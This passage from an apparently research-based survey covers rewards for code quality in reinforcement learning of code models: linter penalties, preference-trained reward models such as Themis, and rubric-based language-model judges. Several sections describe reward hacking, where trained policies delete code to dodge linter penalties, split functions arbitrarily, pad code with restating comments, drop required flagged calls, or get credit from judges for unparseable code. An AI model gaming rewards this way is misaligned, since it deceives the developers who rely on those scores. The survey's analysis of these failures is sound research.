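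Ouyang and colleagues compared the Pylint reward with four others, including one based on tests. They trained four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each on 1,438 hard problems. Two write code from left to right, as most language models do, and two are diffusion models, which fill in and revise many positions at once. They concluded that the Pylint reward is a strong alternative to running tests. For the left-to-right models, training with the test-based reward took about twice as long as training with the simplest text checks, while the Pylint reward added little time.

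The evidence that the Pylint reward improves correctness is weak. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, it changed the number solved by about −5, +1, +4 and +6 for the four models, and each run used a single random seed. All four models improved on MBPP, another set of short problems, by 1.6 to 3.7 percentage points. The reward could plausibly affect correctness, because Pylint's errors include undefined names and other mistakes that make code fail, and each error counts five times as much as a style finding. But when the Pylint reward was added to a mixture that already included tests, one of the models did no better overall and did worse on three of the five benchmarks.

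The study measured only correctness and training time, and Ouyang and colleagues say that their results do not capture readability or maintainability. The published results therefore do not show whether the Pylint reward made the code clearer or only taught the models to add docstrings.

### Assigning findings to tokens

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same adjustment. If an unused import lowers the score of a 15-line function, the update makes all 15 lines less likely, including the 14 that were fine. This averages out over many samples because good lines also appear in answers that score well, but it slows learning.

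A linter reports where each violation occurs, so a trainer can penalize the specific tokens responsible. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026) did this with Ruff, a fast Python linter, in *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*. They trained with PPO instead of GRPO. A common implementation of PPO assigns the score for the whole answer to the last token, but theirs lowers the reward for an unused import at the import line itself. Test results have no position in the code, so the researchers spread them evenly over all the code tokens.

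Penalizing the tokens at the location a linter reports works best when the problem is something the model wrote. A missing docstring has no tokens, so the penalty has to fall on something nearby, such as the function's first line, which may be fine. When a function is too long, no single line is at fault. Even for an unused import, the reported location is slightly misleading, because the import would have been fine if later code had used it.

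Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-Coder model with 1.5 billion parameters on 5,000 examples. Tests made up 70% of the reward, and the rest was split equally among a grammar check, a comparison of how data flows through the program, and the linter Ruff. The share of problems the model solved rose from 46.0% to 65.3% on MBPP and from 41.3% to 55.6% on a version of MBPP with more thorough tests.

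These gains are large, but they show little about the linter's effect. The researchers did not train a version without the Ruff penalty, or one that applied it to the whole answer, so adding the penalty or limiting it to part of the answer might have made no difference. They list these comparisons as future work, along with ways to reduce the reward's length bias. They did not report whether Ruff violations became rarer, and no one rated the code. The tests made up 70% of the reward and the linter 10%, so most of the improvement probably came from the tests.

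### Analyzer penalties without tests

In *Improving Small Language Models for Code Generation with Reinforcement Learning*, Skopin and Kotelnikov (2026) separated the test and linter signals by training two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama3.2-1B, on MBPP with tests only, Ruff penalties only, and both. They recorded correctness, answer length, the severity of Ruff's findings and the types of runtime errors.

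With Ruff penalties alone, the models tended to write shorter answers, which had fewer violations but were not reliably more correct. Deleting code can only lower the penalty, and models learn to delete a line more easily than to fix it. The combined reward reduced this problem and gave the best results, raising the share of problems solved by up to 13 percentage points compared with before training.

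Of the studies that trained on a single linter, this one comes closest to measuring quality because it reports how Ruff's findings changed. But it used Ruff for both training and evaluation. The drop in violations shows that the training worked, but not whether a developer would notice any difference. The same doubt applies to larger models. In a controlled re-evaluation, Kadam found that analyzer-trained models clearly beat best-of-n sampling only on the analyzers' own issue counts.

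### What rules can and cannot detect

Static analyzers are good at finding problems that can be defined precisely from the text of the code. To find an unused import, a linter records each imported name and searches the rest of the file for a use. To find a long function, it counts the lines and checks the total against a limit. A missing annotation appears as an empty field in the parsed program. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, which introduces a reward called REAL, uses missing annotations as its example of poor maintainability.

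Fixing these problems often helps a reader. Removing an unused import spares the reader from wondering why it is there, and annotations on `order_total` would at least show that the third item in each order line is true or false. But a rule checks only its own condition, and a policy can meet that condition without making the code easier to read. For example, it can split a long function at an arbitrary line into two halves that pass six variables between them. Each half is within the length limit, but a reader now has to keep both in mind.

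Other problems depend on what the code means to a person. This function could sit in the same program as `order_total`:

```python
def validate_order(
    order_lines: list[tuple[float, int, bool]], tax_rate: float
) -> float:
    """Validate an order."""
    return order_total(order_lines, tax_rate)
```

The function has a docstring, complete annotations, no unused names and a single statement. If `order_total` has matching annotations and some other part of the program calls `validate_order`, none of the rules described above flags it. But the function only computes a price, so its name and docstring are wrong, and a developer has to open this needless layer to find that out. A linter can check that a docstring exists but not that it is true. Adding this function to a program brings no penalty with `codequal_analyzer`, and with Pylint's formula it raises the score of any program that has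 other findings, because it adds clean statements.

Linters and static analyzers catch only some duplicated logic. Pylint's *duplicate-code / R0801* check reports similar lines in different files. SonarQube also reports duplicated blocks and, according to *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025), rates them as a major issue, above matters of style. These checks compare text, so they miss two functions that do the same job with different names and a different kind of loop. Pylint's check also works only across files, so it can't find duplication within the single-file answers in most of these experiments. It would have missed the twin loops in the quality-trained Qwen's code.

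*ReCatcher* (2025), a tool that checks whether a new code model is worse than the old one, gives some indication of how much ready-made rules can detect. Its developers ran Pylint on code that people had already labeled with various kinds of inefficiency, to see which Pylint message matched each kind. Some kinds needed custom checks, and the gaps they found in Pylint included duplication.

No one has measured what share of readability problems linters miss, because there is no agreed list of them to compare against. Security is easier to study, since researchers can establish whether a program is exploitable. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), analyzers flagged only about 5% of the insecure programs in one benchmark. They missed 6% to 20% even in another benchmark built from analyzer findings. Readability rules may do better or worse, but a clean report is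 weak evidence that code has no problems.

The same study found that when a task required behavior that a rule flags, models tended to remove it anyway and break the program, even when the prompt told them to put the task first. The researchers gave models the findings while they wrote code and did not train on them, but a reward applies the same pressure. For instance, Bandit flags some calls to other programs as unsafe. If a task requires such a call, a policy trained with `codequal_analyzer` loses quality points on every correct answer and can recover them by leaving the call out. The researchers suggest letting a model either fix a finding or justify the flagged code by pointing to the task, but a formula that only counts findings gives no credit for a good justification.

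## Reward models trained on developers' preference judgments

A linter does not flag `validate_order`, the function that only computes a price, but a developer who saw the program with and without it would probably prefer the version without it. Reward models bring judgments like this into training. Developers compare pieces of code for the same task, and a language model learns to give each piece a numerical score, with higher scores for the code they preferred. The model can then score new code, including every answer in a GRPO group.

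A reward model trained on developers' preferences has an advantage over a linter because nobody has to define clear code in advance. But developers prefer code for many reasons besides clarity, and the reward model learns from all of them.

### Where the judgments come from

| Source | Question to the developer | Who answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise votes | Which of these two answers is better? | Website visitors, volunteers or paid developers | A person's time for every pair |
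| Ratings with reasons | How strongly do you prefer one, and why? | Developers recruited for a study | More time per pair, plus checks on the written reasons |
| Editor suggestions | None: they accept, edit or ignore a suggestion | Developers at work | Little per choice, but the trainer needs access to people's editors |
| Review comments | What should change before we merge this? | Maintainers and colleagues | Sorting the comments and matching them to later edits |
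| Commits | None: they have already changed the code | The author, and whoever approved the change | Computing time to find changes made for clarity |

*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website that sends a user's request to two unnamed models, runs the code from both, and asks the user which answer is better. Users can also choose "tie" or "both bad", and can optionally mark a preference on particular points, including maintainability. In five months the researchers gathered 14,123 conversations from more than 500 internet addresses without paying anyone, and recruited 15 volunteer experts to contribute more careful ones. After they dropped conversations with fewer than two turns or no code execution, 4,731 votes remained.

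These votes probably reflect what the programs do more than how the code reads. People asked for websites, games and diagrams and saw the finished product running. In one example, two versions of a photo gallery are hard to tell apart as source code, but one is clearly better on screen. The terse and spelled-out versions of `order_total` would produce the same output, so a user who didn't read the code would have no reason to prefer either.

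Zhuo and colleagues also turned the votes into BigCodeReward, a test of how well models predict them. Most language models predicted the votes better when they also received the execution results, such as screenshots, as we would expect if people were voting on results. The website shows both answers only when both are ready, so the speed of a response doesn't influence the vote. Agreement between voters is hard to measure because normally only the person who made the request votes on the answers.

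Researchers can check how reliable developers' votes are by using code pairs with a known right answer. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024), which introduced the CodeFavor preference model, used three developers per pair. Their majority vote scored 84.9% on correctness, 74.9% on efficiency and 59.7% on security. The security score is low mainly because the developers called 73.9% of the pairs equally secure, and each tie counted as half right. On the pairs where they did choose, they must have been right about 87% of the time. Developers could test a program for correctness, but judging security often takes specialist knowledge. Readability has no known right answers, so researchers can only measure how much people agree about it.

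*Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed ratings. The researchers recruited 73 people who had a computer science degree and a background in software engineering and had passed a short test. Each of 2,944 pairs of Python snippets received ratings from three of these people on a six-point scale, from 0 (strongly prefer A) to 5 (strongly prefer B), with no neutral option. The snippets in a pair differed in one respect: comments, division into functions, computational complexity (how running time and memory grow with the input) or readability. The researchers also collected written reasons for 514 of the slight preferences, and screened out people who might have used a language model to write them.

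The raters disagreed a lot. On average, two people's ratings of the same pair differed by 1.49 points for readability, 1.67 for complexity, 1.81 for division into functions and 1.93 for comments. Ratings picked at random from the scale would differ by 1.94 on average. One pair contained two versions of a Fibonacci function, one with few comments and one with many, such as "Base case: if n is 1, return 0". One rater strongly preferred the heavily commented version, and the other two preferred the sparse one. Mokhova and colleagues chose these four qualities because they are matters of taste, so some of the disagreement reflects lasting differences between people rather than careless answers.

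More specific questions seem to produce more agreement. For his controlled comparison of techniques, Kadam rated code from 1 to 5 for readability and maintainability, using a written description of each grade. A second engineer rated 383 of the same outputs without seeing his ratings, and their agreement was 0.63, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors often disagreed about which of two written critiques of the same code was better overall, but agreed much more when given a description of a bug planted in the code. By the same logic, "Which version would you rather edit if the bulk threshold changed?" should get more consistent answers than "Which version is better?"

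Editor suggestions are much cheaper to collect per choice, but little of this data is public. Copilot Arena shows developers two suggestions in their editor and records which one they take. Zhuo and colleagues list 114 published instances from it, compared with about 14,000 conversations of their own. Developers may accept a suggestion because it is clear, or just because it is short, appears quickly or is close to what they were about to type. Later edits are more informative. If someone accepts the terse version of `order_total` and then renames `a` to `order_lines`, the two versions form a preference pair about naming. But many edits add behavior instead, and usually only one person sees each suggestion.

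Review comments come with a reason, so a trainer can pick out the ones about clarity and pair the code before each comment with the code after it. But reviewers also comment on bugs, missing tests and whether the project wants the change, and a reviewer who doesn't mention a bad name may have been short of time. Reviewers also disagree about whether to accept a patch. In METR's study, maintainers rejected many human-written patches that their projects had already merged.

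Commits are by far the most plentiful source of preference judgments. The trainer assumes that the code after a commit is better than the code before it, since the author thought the change worth making and someone usually approved it. But the new code is often less readable, because a commit that adds a feature normally makes the code longer and more complicated. The usefulness of commits for training a readability reward therefore depends almost entirely on finding the ones meant to make code clearer.

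### From choices to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which Zhuo and colleagues also use to rank language models from votes. It assumes that each piece of code has a score r, and that the difference between two scores determines how likely people are to prefer one piece to the other:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

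The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. To train the reward model, the trainer adjusts its weights to reduce the following loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose a reward model gives the spelled-out `order_total` a score of 1.5 and the terse version 0.3. The difference is 1.2, so the predicted probability that a developer prefers the spelled-out version is 0.77. If the developer did prefer it, the loss is −ln 0.77 = 0.26, and training widens the gap slightly. If the developer preferred the terse version, the loss is −ln 0.23 = 1.46, and training narrows the gap, with a gradient more than three times as large.

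When people disagree, the best-fitting difference between the two versions' scores is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share who prefer the first version. It is 0.41 if six developers in ten prefer it and 2.20 if nine in ten do. The difference therefore measures how consistently people prefer one version, not how much easier it is to read. Nearly everyone will prefer a version with a typo corrected, so that fix can produce a larger difference than a restructuring that saves most readers several minutes but that some of them dislike. Taking a majority vote before training discards even the information about consistency, because a two-to-one vote is then treated the same as a unanimous one.

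Only differences between scores affect the loss. If the reward model added 100 to every score, its predicted preferences would stay the same, so a score of 1.5 means nothing by itself. GRPO removes any constant offset by subtracting the group's average, but the arbitrary zero point causes problems when these scores are mixed with fixed rewards, such as zero for code that doesn't parse.

### How *Themis* collected over 350,000 pairs

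*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) presents the largest open collection of code preferences so far and a family of reward models trained on it. The collection covers eight languages (C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby) and five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, security, and readability and maintainability combined. Almost none of the pairs required anyone to vote, which made it possible to build a collection more than 70 times the size of the BigCodeArena set.

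| Source of pairs | Number |
|---|---|
| GitHub commits, before and after | 126,586 |
| Code search data, with a relevant and a less relevant result | 77,153 |
| Answers with and without a bug that a model inserted | 54,969 |
| Programs that differ in speed or memory use | 46,431 |
| Vulnerable code and its repair | 39,044 |
| Failing and passing contest programs | The remainder |

The commits are the most important source for readability, since the bugs, contest programs and security repairs concern other criteria. Paul and colleagues selected them as follows:

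1. They searched public GitHub archives for commits that changed a single file in an openly licensed project.
2. For each criterion, they had language models generate search terms, which they used to find example commits. The terms for readability and maintainability include "clean up", "dead code", "pep8" (a Python style guide) and "reduce nest". They used the examples to train a classifier, which then found more commits of the same kind.
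3. They kept commits that belonged to merged pull requests and that nobody had reverted. The projects needed at least 15 stars, 5 contributors and 10 reported issues.
4. Several language models read the old file, the new file and the commit message, and rated from 1 to 5 how much the change improved the criterion. The researchers dropped commits without a clear single purpose.
5. A language model wrote a request that either version of the file could plausibly answer, so that the wording would not favor one of them.
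6. The new file became the preferred answer and the old file the rejected one.

The label on each pair combines one author's decision to make the change, a project's decision to merge it, and several language models' judgments that it made the code more readable. No developer answered a question about readability. A reward model trained on these pairs will therefore partly reproduce the language models' judgments, which may differ from what developers find easy to understand.

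### One reward model for five criteria

A change can improve code on one criterion and worsen it on another. Faster code, for example, is often harder to follow. A reward model trained on all 350,000 pairs without the criterion behind each preference would learn an average of the five criteria. Paul and colleagues therefore put the criterion into the prompt, before the task and the code. The text for readability and maintainability covers clear names, consistent formatting, division into modules, and comments where necessary. Of the training examples, 65% named one criterion, 20% listed all five and 15% named none, so the reward model also works when the prompt names no criterion.

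The reward models started from Qwen3 models of six sizes, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Each model trained first on about 110,000 general preference pairs, mostly about whether answers were helpful and harmless, and then on the code pairs. Two extra terms in the loss made training more stable. One trains the model to keep predicting the preferred code token by token, and the other keeps the scores from drifting far from zero.

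The full version of the 8-billion-parameter model chose the preferred code in 86.1% of the readability pairs. Its accuracy fell to 82.5% when the prompt listed all five criteria at once, and a version that never saw a criterion in training reached 82.1%. A version trained only on correctness pairs reached 62.3%, so learning to recognize correct code does little to help a model judge readability.

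A version trained only on the readability pairs reached just 71.1%. Paul and colleagues suggest that learning one criterion helps the model learn the others. This is plausible, but this version also had far fewer pairs to learn from.

### How accurate *Themis* is on readability

To test the reward models, Paul and colleagues assembled about 8,900 more pairs, on which random guessing would be right half the time. The 1,499 pairs that concern readability and maintainability consist of 1,371 from commits and 128 Python fixes for maintainability problems that the static analyzer CodeQL had confirmed.

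| Reward model | All readability pairs | Commit pairs | CodeQL-confirmed fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themis, 32 billion parameters | 87.6% | 90.2% | 59.4% |
| Themis, 8 billion | 86.1% | 88.4% | 60.9% |
| Themis, 0.6 billion | 78.8% | 80.0% | 65.6% |
| Athene, 70 billion | 75.5% | 77.5% | 53.9% |
| Skywork V2, 8 billion | 75.1% | 77.0% | 54.7% |
| InternLM2, 1.8 billion | 64.7% | 64.5% | 67.2% |

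Athene had the best overall readability score of the earlier reward models, but even the smallest Themis model scored higher. Themis also did far better than reward models that write out a grade instead of computing a score, some of which got fewer than 30% of the pairs right. Paul and colleagues attribute this to written grades often being too coarse to distinguish two similar pieces of code.

The large gain appears only on the commit pairs. On the CodeQL fixes, the 32-billion-parameter model's score is barely distinguishable from guessing, because with only 128 pairs the margin of error is about 8.5 percentage points. Making the model larger didn't help, and the small InternLM2 model, which wasn't trained specifically on code preferences, scored highest of the six.

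One explanation is that the fixes are harder. CodeQL can flag a problem that takes only a small edit to repair, and most earlier reward models also scored close to 50% on the fixes. The other explanation is that the commit test is too similar to the training data. The researchers selected both sets of commits with the same method, so they contain the same kinds of cleanup, approved by the same kind of language model. The reward model can't have memorized the test commits, which are newer and come from different projects, but it could have learned what a typical cleanup commit looks like. It would then do well on the commits and badly on the fixes. Both explanations are probably partly right, and the 90.2% should not count as a measure of how well the model recognizes readable code in general.

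Paul and colleagues also tested the reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect programs that other researchers had altered to mislead a grader. The largest Themis model still chose the correct program 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the language, while the smallest was close to guessing. Athene was also close to guessing, at 52% to 54%, despite its good readability score on ordinary pairs. The test covered only correctness. Paul and colleagues did not check whether superficial changes could raise a readability score.

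### How a reward model learns surface cues

The Bradley–Terry loss falls whenever the reward model learns any feature that predicts which code people preferred. Suppose developers like useful comments, so the preferred code has more comments in 70% of the pairs. A reward model that only counted comments would pick the preferred code 70% of the time. Counting comments is much easier than judging whether a comment adds information, so the model is likely to learn to count first.

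This does little harm while the model scores code that people wrote for other people, because comments in such code are often useful. In reinforcement learning the policy can write any code that raises its reward, such as this:

```python
def order_total(a, t):
    # Set r to zero
    r = 0
    # Loop over a
    for x in a:
        # Check that x[2] is false
        if not x[2]:
            # Add to r
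            r += x[0] * x[1] * (0.9 if x[1] >= 10 else 1)
    # Return the result
    return r * (1 + t)
```

Comments now make up 5 of the 11 lines, but a reader still doesn't know what `x[2]` means. A reward model that relies on comment density would score this version higher than the terse one, and training with it would push the policy to write more code like this.

Length is the best-documented cue. Kadam cites a finding from general chat models that a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement from training on human feedback. He warns that readability rewards from language-model judges face the same problem, and found no study of code that controls for it. Whether a code reward model favors long or short code probably depends on where its preference pairs come from. People voting on a website may favor fuller answers, which would reward long code, while cleanup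 commits often delete code, which would reward short code, as the Maintainability Index does.

Formatting can similarly mislead a reward model. If many cleanup commits run an automatic formatter, the model can learn to recognize the formatter's layout. If one answer in every pair comes from a language model, the reward model can learn to recognize that model's style instead of the quality people were judging. Mokhova and colleagues faced this risk because they took sparsely commented code from existing collections and had a language model write the heavily commented counterparts. They read the results to make sure the style had not changed in other ways.

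### Pairs that remove the cues

The most direct way to keep a reward model from relying on a cue such as length is to balance the preference pairs. If developers prefer the longer code in exactly half of the pairs, length alone doesn't predict their choice. Balancing works only for cues that someone has thought of and can count, and it can fail within subgroups. If developers prefer the longer code in most web page pairs and the shorter code in most algorithm pairs, the dataset can be balanced overall while the reward model still learns to favor long web pages and short algorithms.

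Another option is to make the two pieces of code nearly identical, so that they differ mainly in the quality of interest. Single-purpose commits do this fairly well, because most of the file stays the same and both versions follow the project's conventions. Paul and colleagues did something similar when they had a model insert bugs into working answers. They instructed it to keep the code's structure and not to hint at the bug in any name or comment, so that the reward model couldn't identify the worse answer by its untidy code.

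Trainers can also add pairs in which the cue favors the worse answer. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScaler*, trained a reward model for correctness with added pairs in which the rejected answer solved a different problem, so the model had to rank code that looked good but did not do the task below the preferred answer. For readability, a trainer could pair the terse `order_total` with the over-commented version above and mark the terse one as better. The edits that Wang and Barr used to test readability models, such as scrambling names or inserting dead code, would also make suitable rejected answers. But the trainer would have to decide which version in each pair is better, and Mokhova's raters disagreed about comments roughly as much as random answers would.

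In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained reward models that write an explanation before choosing between two answers. The model first lists the differences between the answers and labels each one material or immaterial. It then turns the material differences into criteria, compares the answers on each criterion, and picks a winner.

To create training examples, Chen and colleagues had a large language model carry out these steps separately. The model wrote the criteria from the list of differences, without seeing the answers. With the answers visible, it might have picked a winner first and then written criteria to justify the choice. The researchers kept only examples in which the model's choice matched the human label.

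They then used reinforcement learning, giving the model a reward of zero if it picked the wrong winner. If it picked the right one, the reward depended on how well its differences and criteria matched the reference ones. A limit on how many could count stopped the model from listing as many as possible. The roughly 109,000 preference pairs came from several collections, including HelpSteer3, a general set of human preferences from Nvidia. Chen and colleagues also used HelpSteer3 to check whether the model identifies the differences that people base their choices on.

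RightDiff had the best average of the models that Chen and colleagues compared on two general benchmarks, one of which penalizes models that are swayed by style. On the code part of that benchmark, however, it scored 63.2%, behind the best competitor's 66.6%. The method also does not carry over directly to readability, because it treats length, decorative formatting and other matters of style as immaterial unless the task asks for them, and some matters of style affect readability. For example, replacing `x[2]` with `is_cancelled` is a material difference, but adding the comment "Loop over a" above a loop is not. Someone would have to decide which differences are material for many kinds of edit.

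### Using the score as a reward

Kadam reviewed studies up to October 2026 and found no well-documented study that used a reward model like Themis in reinforcement learning and then checked readability with independent measures. He also found no peer-reviewed method that uses such a model to pick the most readable of several answers. Paul and colleagues tested how well Themis ranks lists of 40 solutions, but the goal was to find the correct ones.

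The closest evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, who used reward models in place of tests to train for correctness. They trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on 24,000 programming problems, and used tests to measure the results on four benchmarks:

| Reward during training | Average score, 8 billion parameters | Average score, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.0 | 31.8 |
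| Tests | 37.0 | 39.1 |
| Skywork V2 reward model | 29.3 | 35.1 |
| AceCodeRM reward model | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| CodeScaler reward model | 38.6 | 43.4 |

CodeScaler worked better than the tests as a training reward, probably in part because it can give different scores to two failing answers that would get the same pass-or-fail reward. Skywork V2 and AceCodeRM did worse than the tests at both sizes. In a larger run on 44,000 problems, training with Skywork V2 collapsed, so Zhu and colleagues reported the best version from before the collapse.

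The CodeScaler paper credits the reward model's success to its training pairs and to safeguards against reward hacking. The pairs came from a policy partway through reinforcement learning, so the reward model had already seen the kind of code it would have to score. During training, a program extracted the code from each answer and checked that it parsed. Answers that failed this check got a reward of zero. Bradley–Terry scores can be negative, so an answer that failed might have outscored one that passed. To prevent this, the researchers passed each valid answer's score z through ln(1 + e^z), which is always positive.

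Skywork V2 also chose the more readable code in 75.1% of the *Themis* pairs, close to the best result before Themis. Zhu and colleagues found its weakness as a reward for correctness by running tests on the finished policies. No automatic test can check readability in the same way, so a trainer who used Themis as a reward would need developers to read the resulting code, answer questions about it and try to change it.

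## Language-model judges with code-quality rubrics

With a language-model judge, the trainer writes a rubric stating which reasons for preferring one piece of code over another should count. For example, the trainer can tell the judge in plain English to mark down functions whose names do not match what they do, such as a `validate_order` function that only computes a price. A reward model learns from preference pairs without anyone specifying those reasons.

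According to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025), a language-model judge is usually given the rubric in its prompt and replies with a number on a scale or a yes-or-no verdict. The paper advises researchers to check these replies against human judgment. In one of its examples, Llama-2's grades for written software requirements agreed moderately with experts' grades on simple requirements but poorly on complex ones.

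### From a rubric to a reward

The trainer first decides what to show the judge. A diff, which lists the lines a change adds and removes, takes little compute to grade but omits most of the surrounding code. The whole file also shows the conventions the new code should follow. Only the repository shows whether a similar function already exists elsewhere. More context increases the compute needed for each grade, and the judge can miss relevant lines. Some trainers also supply a reference solution or the results of running the code.

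Suppose the task is to give members 5% off before tax, starting from the spelled-out version of `order_total`. The policy submits this diff, in which a plus sign marks a new line and a minus sign a removed one:

```diff
-def order_total(order_lines, tax_rate):
+def order_total(order_lines, tax_rate, m=False):
     subtotal = 0
     for price, quantity, is_cancelled in order_lines:
         if is_cancelled:
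             continue
         factor = BULK_PRICE_FACTOR if quantity >= BULK_QUANTITY else 1
         subtotal += price * quantity * factor
+    # Multiply the subtotal by 0.95 if m is true
+    if m:
+        subtotal *= 0.95
     return subtotal * (1 + tax_rate)
```

A five-item readability rubric might look like this. The grade descriptions are called anchors, and the last column shows the grades this diff should get.

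| Criterion | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | Weight | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | A new name is misleading or meaningless | A new name is vague | Every new name fits what it stands for | 30% | 0 |
| Values | A new number has no clear purpose | Nearby code suggests its purpose | Its purpose is named or obvious | 20% | 1 |
| Comments | New comments are false or only restate the code | Some restate the code | All add information, or none are needed | 10% | 0 |
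| Control flow | The new code takes several readings to follow | One part needs a second reading | It reads straight through | 20% | 2 |
| Scope | Most changes have nothing to do with the task | A few do not | Every change serves the task | 20% | 2 |

To get a quality score Q between 0 and 1, the trainer divides each grade by 2, multiplies it by its weight and adds up the results:

Q = 0.30 × 0 + 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0 + 0.20 × 1 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.50

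If failing answers get a reward of zero and passing ones get 0.8 + 0.2Q, this diff earns 0.90 because it passes the tests. Renaming `m` to `is_member`, moving 0.95 into a constant `MEMBER_PRICE_FACTOR`, and deleting the comment would raise the reward to 1.00.

Small differences in a rubric's wording change what the policy learns. The comments criterion gives full marks when no comment is needed, so adding one to every line earns no extra reward. By contrast, *CodeUltraFeedback* (2024) includes comments and documentation in all its readability principles. A trainer could also draw the criteria from a single repository's conventions, which this general rubric doesn't cover.

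Tasks often have different numbers of criteria, so trainers usually rescale the total score to a common range. *PrismaCoder* (2026) does this for code that produces images. A judge applies one set of criteria to the code and another to the rendered result, and GRPO uses the combined score as its reward. Code that fails to run gets zero without being judged.

### Noise and repeated grading

Judges do not always give the same code the same grade. *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025) reports that between 9.37% and 14.58% of evaluations gave varying scores when repeated.

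If the judge's score on the values criterion above varies between 0 and 1, the reward changes by only 0.02. But GRPO scales up small differences within a group, so when eight passing answers are equally readable, noise alone determines which ones become more probable. Averaging several gradings helps when the answers differ in quality, because it makes the noise smaller relative to that difference. It does little for a group of equally good answers, since the remaining noise still determines their ranking. Averaging also does not remove bias that appears in every grading.

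*RAR^2* (2026) has the judge repeat its grading and counts a grade toward the reward only if it is consistent across repeats and separates some responses from others. The paper reports better results than strong baselines on several benchmarks, and a training signal that agrees more closely with experts. The repeated gradings can run in parallel, so they increase cost more than latency.

A language-model judge can be inexpensive to use. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a 50-step reinforcement learning run in which the judge cost about $12. The task was following written instructions, with about seven yes-or-no criteria per prompt. The average score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the last two. The researchers also had a different judge grade new answers from the original model and from the model at step 25. Those grades also showed an improvement,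 but the researchers call this check inconclusive.

### Grading how an agent works

Most published training studies have used judges to score something other than readability. *Decomposer*, the music-to-code system, is an exception, with five general readability criteria in its reward. In the most detailed study of software agents, the judge grades the agent's working process rather than the code it produces.

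Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, wanted to discourage habits that tests cannot detect, such as opening files that do not exist or calling the same tool again and again. Their judge, which they call a generative reward model, grades each proposed action from 0 to 4 on four rubrics of equal weight:

- Workflow: whether the agent follows the prescribed steps, such as reproducing the bug and running tests.
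- Information gain: whether the action moves the work forward or produces useful evidence.
- Strategic view: whether the agent uses what it has already learned to plan the next step.
- Error control: whether it avoids syntax mistakes, needless errors and unproductive loops.

The judge also sees the correct patch. At each step, the agent, a model with 36 billion parameters, proposes three or five actions, and only the one with the highest grade runs. In another version, the judge compares two stretches of five or seven steps at a time. The researchers kept only attempts whose final patch passed the tests and fine-tuned the agent on 500 of them. Huang and colleagues used the grades only to select training examples and left their use as a reinforcement learning reward to future work.

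They compared this with fine-tuning on attempts selected by tests alone, and measured the results on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified:

| How the training attempts were selected | Issues solved | Average steps | Attempts with avoidable errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 28.0% | – | – |
| Tests only | 36.6% | 35.2 | 32.7% |
| Tests, and the best of 3 actions | 39.3% | 34.3 | 31.3% |
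| Tests, and the best of 5 actions | 42.6% | 32.0 | 27.8% |
| Tests, and the best of 3 seven-step stretches | 40.2% | 33.8 | 28.2% |
| Tests, and the best of 3 five-step stretches | 40.5% | 33.8 | 27.4% |

All four judged versions beat the baseline, although a gap of 2.7 points on 500 issues could be due to chance. The rubrics may not explain all of the improvement, because the judge was also given the correct patch and chose among several actions at every step.

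In a second experiment, the starting agent solved 48.0% of the issues and the judge solved only 43%. The agent solved 46.8% after training on attempts selected by tests alone, and 50.6% when the judge was also used to select them. A judge can therefore improve an agent that is better at the task than the judge is, at least when the judge can see the answer.

These results are not direct evidence about readability. An agent can reproduce the bug, avoid errors, run the tests and still submit a patch with an unclear parameter name such as `m`. The four rubrics would hardly penalize the unclear name, and the researchers did not measure the quality of the patches.

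### Approving code that cannot run

A judge that reads code without running it can miss damage that any Python parser would catch. Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, repeated an earlier evaluation of three versions of Qwen-2.5-7B: the original model, one trained with GRPO using execution tests as the reward, and one trained with GRPO using a strong judge as the reward. The evaluation's judge, Qwen-2.5-72B, read the problem, a reference and the answer, and replied "correct" or "incorrect". It did not grade readability or any other quality.

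The models answered 421 short Python problems, 32 times each in the first run and 128 times each in the second, which used different hardware. The last two columns give the share of problems with at least one success in the second run.

| Model | Unparseable code, first run | Unparseable code, second run | Judge approved an answer | An answer passed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.39% | 0.40% | 97.15% | 44.18% |
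| Trained on tests | 0.42% | 63.04% | 95.25% | 30.17% |
| Trained on a judge | 0.42% | 66.90% | 96.44% | 28.27% |

Nearly all of the judge-trained model's broken answers had an extra closing bracket or one of the wrong type. Yet its score from the judge fell only from 96.67% to 93.95%, counting 32 attempts per problem in both runs.

That drop is small partly because the measure is lenient, counting one approval in 32 attempts as a success. With one attempt per problem, the judge-trained model scored 16 points below the original on the judge's ratings and 22 points below on the tests. The approval rate for individual answers matters more for training, because GRPO rewards each answer separately. The judge approved 60.56% of the judge-trained model's unparseable answers and 83.35% of its parseable ones. As a reward, it would have favored valid code but still given full credit to most of the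 unparseable answers.

The study does not show that training on a judge broke the model, because the model trained on tests broke almost as badly. Both models went through the same release process, so Fetanat treats the failures as closer to one incident than two. Records of the original model files and software setup are incomplete, and a fault in loading the trained models could have caused the failures. Fetanat does not attribute them to GRPO or reward hacking.

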